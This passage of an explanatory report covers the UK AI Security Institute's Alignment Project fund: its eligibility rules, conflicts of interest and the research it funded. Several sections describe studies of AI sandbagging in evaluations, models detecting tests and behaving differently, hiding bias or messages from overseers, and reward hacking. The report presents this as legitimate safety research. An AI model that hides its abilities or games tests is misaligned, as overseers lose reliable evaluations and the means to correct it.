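This is vague for a fund meant to support independent research, because a backer could in principle ask for a delay or a cut. At least one team, the ELLIS Institute, said that its results would be open source, including its benchmarks and code.

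### How long projects could last

AISI gave applicants differing advice on project length, recommending four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general. The cost guidance mentions only the shorter period, and gives it as the reason for excluding long-term equipment.

Four to six months is very short for academic research. One applicant pointed out that the schedule left no time to recruit, since projects were supposed to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timelines and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. It was also willing to consider later start dates, such as March 2026.

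AISI does not seem to have kept to the shorter period. The ELLIS Institute's grant comes from DSIT, AISI's parent department, and pays five researchers to work full time for two years. The recommendation may still have discouraged researchers from applying if they took it literally and thought their projects would need longer.

### Companies, equity and the £315,000 limit

Universities and nonprofits could receive grants, while companies could receive venture capital in exchange for equity. No such investment is public. Some may have been made, since investors do not always announce their deals, but the £27 million and the 60 awards are not evidence of any.

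A company that wanted a grant instead could be ruled out by Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022. The Act restricts public subsidies that could distort competition, with lighter rules for small amounts, known as minimal financial assistance. AISI told applicants that an "enterprise" could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 of such assistance in the past three financial years.

Whether the limit applies depends on what an organisation does, not only on its legal form. It applies to enterprises, which are organisations that offer goods or services on a market. A university doing basic research is not an enterprise, but a research body that sells AI models might be, even if it is a nonprofit. A start-up that had already received £400,000 in small subsidies for other work would be over the limit, and might be able to join the fund only through private investment.

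### Computing credits

At launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in AWS credits, which would be about £83,000 per project if split evenly among 60 projects. A team that trains models could use far more than that, while a theorist needs almost no computing.

AISI told applicants that it also had credits from other providers, and that projects needing dedicated hardware for security could ask for it. By August 2026, it was also offering API credits, which pay for using AI models that run on a company's servers. AISI has not published how much computing the projects received.

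### Whether backers could influence the choice

Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria, which is normal in a shared application process, so the five published criteria may not have been the only ones used. The guidance did not include the funders' own criteria, and AISI has not said which funders used any.

OpenAI says its money did not influence selection, and it is the only backer known to have addressed the question directly. The timing supports its statement, since AISI had planned to finish shortlisting in September 2025 and make its decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant only in February 2026.

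The founding backers, by contrast, were there from the start. In the launch press release, Anthropic, AWS, Schmidt Sciences and others explained why they supported the fund, but none mentioned selection. There is no public sign that any company favoured or blocked a proposal, but nobody outside the coalition can check whether one did.

AISI probably had more influence, because its researchers had shaped the research agenda and the Research Sponsors then scored the expressions of interest. The independent panel protected against sponsors who had become attached to their proposals, but it could not reconsider a good idea that a sponsor had turned down in September. AISI did say it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

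### Two advisers with other roles

Yoshua Bengio advises the fund and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero's project was one of three that AISI described in its announcement, where it named Bengio as the founder but did not mention that he advised the fund. The UK government listed him as an adviser in its press release but did not mention LawZero. Both roles had been public since the fund launched, when Schmidt Sciences introduced him in one sentence as a member of the advisory board and the founder of LawZero.

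Zico Kolter's position is almost the reverse, because his other organisation, OpenAI, gives money to the fund. He sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and chairs its safety committee, a post he still held in September 2026. He is not on the for-profit company's board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he can attend all that board's meetings as an observer. Kolter has also received a research grant from Schmidt Sciences, another of the fund's backers. He was advising the fund almost seven months before OpenAI joined it. The UK AI Security Institute lists only his university post on the fund's website.

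The field is small, so a fund that excluded everyone with ties to an AI company or a possible grantee would lose many of the people best qualified to advise it. Funds usually have such people declare their interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. The advisers' published role does not include choosing projects, and nothing public suggests that Bengio had a part in LawZero's award or that Kolter acted on OpenAI's behalf.

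AISI has not published the names of the people on the assessment panel or the selection board, its rules for judging conflicts of interest, or a record of who stepped aside from which decision. Publishing that record alone would answer most of the questions about LawZero's grant.

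## The 60 projects and their first results

AISI described three of the 60 funded projects in its February 2026 announcement, which links to a full list. The grantees' institutions have described at least eight more. These eleven are based in the United States, Canada, Germany and France, while the portfolio covers eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Ten of the eleven are at universities or research institutes, but the share may be lower among the other 49, since universities tend to advertise their grants.

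| Researchers | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Nonprofit, Canada | An AI system that proposes and checks explanations |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale, MIT | Incentives and memory for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | A training method with more predictable outcomes |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system |
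| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford | The data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse School of Economics, Northwestern | Misalignment and trust between people and AI |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that notice when someone is testing them |
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
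| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta | Whether further training can correct stubborn misbehaviour |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta | Measuring very rare failures |

The details of the Van Roy and Duchi projects come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and those of the Smolin and Dworczak project from Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). AISI wanted to recruit researchers from outside AI safety, and largely did so in these eleven cases. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are economists who have worked together for two decades on designing rules for people with private information.

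### Building and training AI differently

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, which is intended to be safe by design. The AI Security Institute describes the project as having two linked parts, the first of which concerns the model's training data. Language models learn by imitating text, much of it from the web, including errors, propaganda and examples of people deceiving each other. Scientist AI is meant to keep track of where a text came from and how far to trust it. If a website claims that a vitamin cures cancer, the system should learn that the website makes this claim, without learning to repeat it as fact.

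The second part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow what they are doing. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a component with no goals of its own has no reason to deceive.

Readable messages help only if they contain the reasoning that matters. LawZero cannot assume that they do, because the fund's research agenda lists hidden messages in ordinary AI output as an open problem. AISI describes only the checker as having low agency, which leaves open whether the component that searches for hypotheses could develop goals.

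Silverstein and Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Training is like a ball rolling through a landscape where height represents error. With today's optimisers, the ball in effect loses energy to friction and settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction, so the ball keeps moving and the equations of motion determine how much time it spends in each region. If it explores widely enough, researchers can calculate the odds of different outcomes in advance.

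The project will test ECD at a larger scale, together with a change to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Attention has symmetries, which are rotations of its internal vectors that leave the output unchanged. In frictionless motion, such a symmetry keeps some quantity constant, which limits where the ball can go. Breaking the symmetry should therefore help the ball explore.

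*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), which Silverstein co-wrote, laid some of the groundwork before the awards. Its acknowledgements credit Simons funding and the Miller Institute, so it is not a result of the grant.

AISI hopes that predictable training will eventually let developers steer a model towards aligned behaviour. To do that, they would also need to know which regions of the landscape contain aligned models. If the odds of reaching a parameter setting depend only on its error, ECD would not distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when someone can check. It would be more likely to produce whichever kind has more parameter settings, which could be the second.

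### When an AI has a reason to hide its abilities

Bergemann and Morris use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. They plan to study how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what it should remember or forget. Unlike an employer with an employee, a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, and can, for example, make it forget each test so that it cannot use one test to prepare for the next.

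The project's September 2026 paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is about incentives, and none of its five worked examples concerns memory. It studies a developer who does not know what an AI system wants or what it can do. The system can hide an ability in an evaluation, which is known as sandbagging, but it cannot fake one it lacks.

Most of the examples use the same simple model. The right action is a number, θ, and the human's loss is the square of the distance between θ and the action the AI takes. The AI prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias. If θ is 10 and b is 2, the AI prefers 12, and taking that action gives the human a loss of 4. In the sandbagging example, the developer evaluates the AI and then decides which actions to allow, for example by setting how much access it has to a computer.

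The value of the evaluation depends on how ability and bias are related:

- If more capable systems are less biased, the developer does as well as if she had known the AI's ability and bias from the start. She can give capable systems more freedom, so they have nothing to gain by pretending to be weak.
- If more capable systems are more biased, the evaluation is useless. The developer would want to restrict capable systems more tightly, so they would pretend to be weak. She can do no better than allow every system the same actions.

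AI companies already use evaluations to decide how widely to deploy a model. In this example, the practice fails when the most capable systems are also the least aligned, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Real evaluators have options that the example leaves out, such as training a model further to bring out abilities it may be hiding.

Bergemann and colleagues also examine interpretability, which they treat as a developer's certainty about an AI's bias. They find that it complements alignment, so progress on one makes progress on the other more valuable. A developer who has reduced a system's average bias still has to restrict it if she is very unsure how biased her particular system is.

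Their most hopeful result concerns a form of scalable oversight in which a weak AI oversees a strong one. The developer draws up a menu of reward schemes, and the weak AI chooses one for the strong AI. With a suitable menu, the strong AI takes the action the human wants even if both systems are biased and the developer knows neither bias. The weak AI need not know the right action, but it must be able to see the strong AI's bias, perhaps by reading the reasoning the strong AI writes before acting. This condition is demanding because the strong AI may hide its bias by leaving it out of that reasoning.

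Another result concerns AI agents that report on each other. If the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough, the developer can score their reports so that honesty earns more reward, and can then bring about any outcome she wants. This would be impractical with employees because the rewards may have to be enormous, but rewards in AI training are numbers that the developer can increase freely. It is an open question whether today's systems have beliefs about each other that are detailed enough for the method to work.

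Bergemann and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and its basic setting as oversimplified. The paper contains no experiments. They acknowledge no financial support other than their Alignment Project grant.

### Behaviour that tests miss

The team at the ELLIS Institute is studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave well in every safety test and differently in use. The researchers will develop ways to measure test awareness, deliberately train models to have it so that others can study it, and look for ways to reduce it. If suppressing a model's test awareness by changing its internal activity makes it misbehave in a test it used to pass, the original result overstated how safe the model was.

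Open-source benchmarks would let other researchers check the team's results, but published tests can end up in the training data of later models, which could make the tests easier for those models to recognise.

Ordinary testing can also miss failures that a model is not hiding, because some are too rare to show up. Jiang's project is about these rare failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. A company that serves a billion requests would still see about a thousand failures. With ordinary testing, the tester would need about three million prompts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

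Statisticians in other fields have methods for this, which Brooks says are underused for language models. One common approach is to deliberately make the rare event more frequent and then correct for that. This is harder with a model that has a hidden trigger, because researchers first have to find the kind of input that makes it fail.

Kong, the other Alberta grantee, is studying what developers can do once they have found a problem. He will test whether they can correct misbehaviour by training a model further while people are using it, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where both researchers are fellows. The misbehaviour includes reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score. A negative result would also be useful, because it would mean that developers need more fundamental safeguards.

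The other two Canadian projects differ more in subject. Jin will use game theory to look for guarantees about AI agents that work together, because checking each agent separately may miss problems that arise between them. Kahn's project is closer to basic science. He will generate data from simulated particle physics, where researchers know the true underlying parameters, and use it to test whether models learn those parameters or only surface patterns.

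### Can developers teach principles before behaviour?

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the published experiments described here that credit the fund. It examines a technique that several AI companies have studied. Most of the researchers work at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and one is at Resolution. The fund and Coefficient Giving both helped pay for the work.

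Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text. Later, in post-training, they use examples and rewards to teach it to behave as an assistant. Alignment midtraining comes between these two stages. Developers train the model on many documents about how an AI should behave, written like ordinary web pages or articles. They hope it will learn the principles and apply them in situations that post-training does not cover.

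Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They wrote one set of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a list of rules that covers matters such as a crew's skill and how much work it has had that year but never mentions cost. A second set described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

The main experiment had four steps:

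1. Train a model on one set of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.
2. Train it to follow instructions in general.
3. Show it 8,192 examples of the dispatching task in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice.
4. Test it on cases in which they lead to different choices.

The third step recreates a problem from the fund's learning theory agenda, in which two rules fit all the training data. Midtraining worked well here. A model midtrained on text about the charter followed it in 90% of the test cases, and one midtrained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

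The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive.

| Midtraining documents | Task examples | Choices that fit the midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

These figures are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens (word fragments) of midtraining. Baines and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in two smaller models and with other amounts of midtraining, up to a billion tokens. The charter model switched almost completely to profit, but the profit model ended up close to an even split.

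The result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples gave the model no evidence about which motive should win. The model relied on the 164 clear examples over a large number of descriptions. The result still matters in practice because developers can hardly guarantee that none of their post-training data rewards the wrong thing.

Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. In conversation, the charter model that had switched to profit showed about as much knowledge of the charter as the one that still followed it, and endorsed it about as much. It had also become more sensitive to price, and followed the charter less often when doing so was more expensive.

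### Rules without examples

A second experiment tested whether a model would apply principles it had never practised. Baines and colleagues included all seven of the charter's clauses in the midtraining documents but only five in the task examples, which this time all favoured the charter. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 19% of the time without midtraining on the charter and 53% with it. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

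Even that improvement came partly from examples in the midtraining documents, which included stories of AI dispatchers applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced these stories with general descriptions of dispatchers who followed the clauses, the improvement shrank in both models. This is a problem for the more ambitious hopes for midtraining, since developers cannot write examples for every situation a very capable system might face.

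A separate test used Python 4, a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The models read descriptions of eight rules and then saw examples of four. As training on the examples continued, the models followed the other four rules less often.

The kind of post-training also made a difference. After training on the ambiguous examples, another Google model, Gemma 4 26B, was 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter if it had been midtrained on it. When the researchers trained the model by reward instead, without letting it reason first, midtraining raised that likelihood by eight points, and the model mostly chose profit. A version that could reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the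 rules or was ignoring them.

The researchers ran most conditions only once, on a few model families, and the dispatching task is far simpler than the decisions a real AI agent makes. Their general instruction training was also much shorter than normal post-training. They copied public methods and expect AI companies to have better ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that midtraining can be fragile, but weaker evidence about how well it works in commercial models.

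Other research has had mixed results. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI, improved behaviour in situations the training had not covered. Some of the improvement remained after later training by reward. But researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. The methods differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

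Baines and colleagues conclude that there is too little public evidence to be confident that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. Anthropic, which backs the fund, has published favourable results on midtraining, so a grantee has publicly questioned a method that a backer is developing.

### What it is too early to judge

Other research from the fund includes *How to Avoid Debate*, the theory paper on interactive proofs. Papers like these show that some grantees are already producing work on the problems AISI set and publishing negative results. They do not yet show whether the fund has led any AI company to change how it trains or tests its models. The projects also run on different schedules. The Canadian grants are initially for one year, while the ELLIS team has two years and may not finish before 2028.

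In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s home page for the fund listed the size of the first round but no results or evaluation. The monthly calls and final reports should provide much of the material AISI would need for an evaluation.

Evaluators will find it harder to work out what would have happened without the money. Baines and colleagues had a second funder, and established professors such as Bergemann and Morris might have found other funding. Tracking the 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI turned down could help. They were probably weaker on average than the winners, but if most went ahead with other funding, counting papers would overstate the grants' effect.
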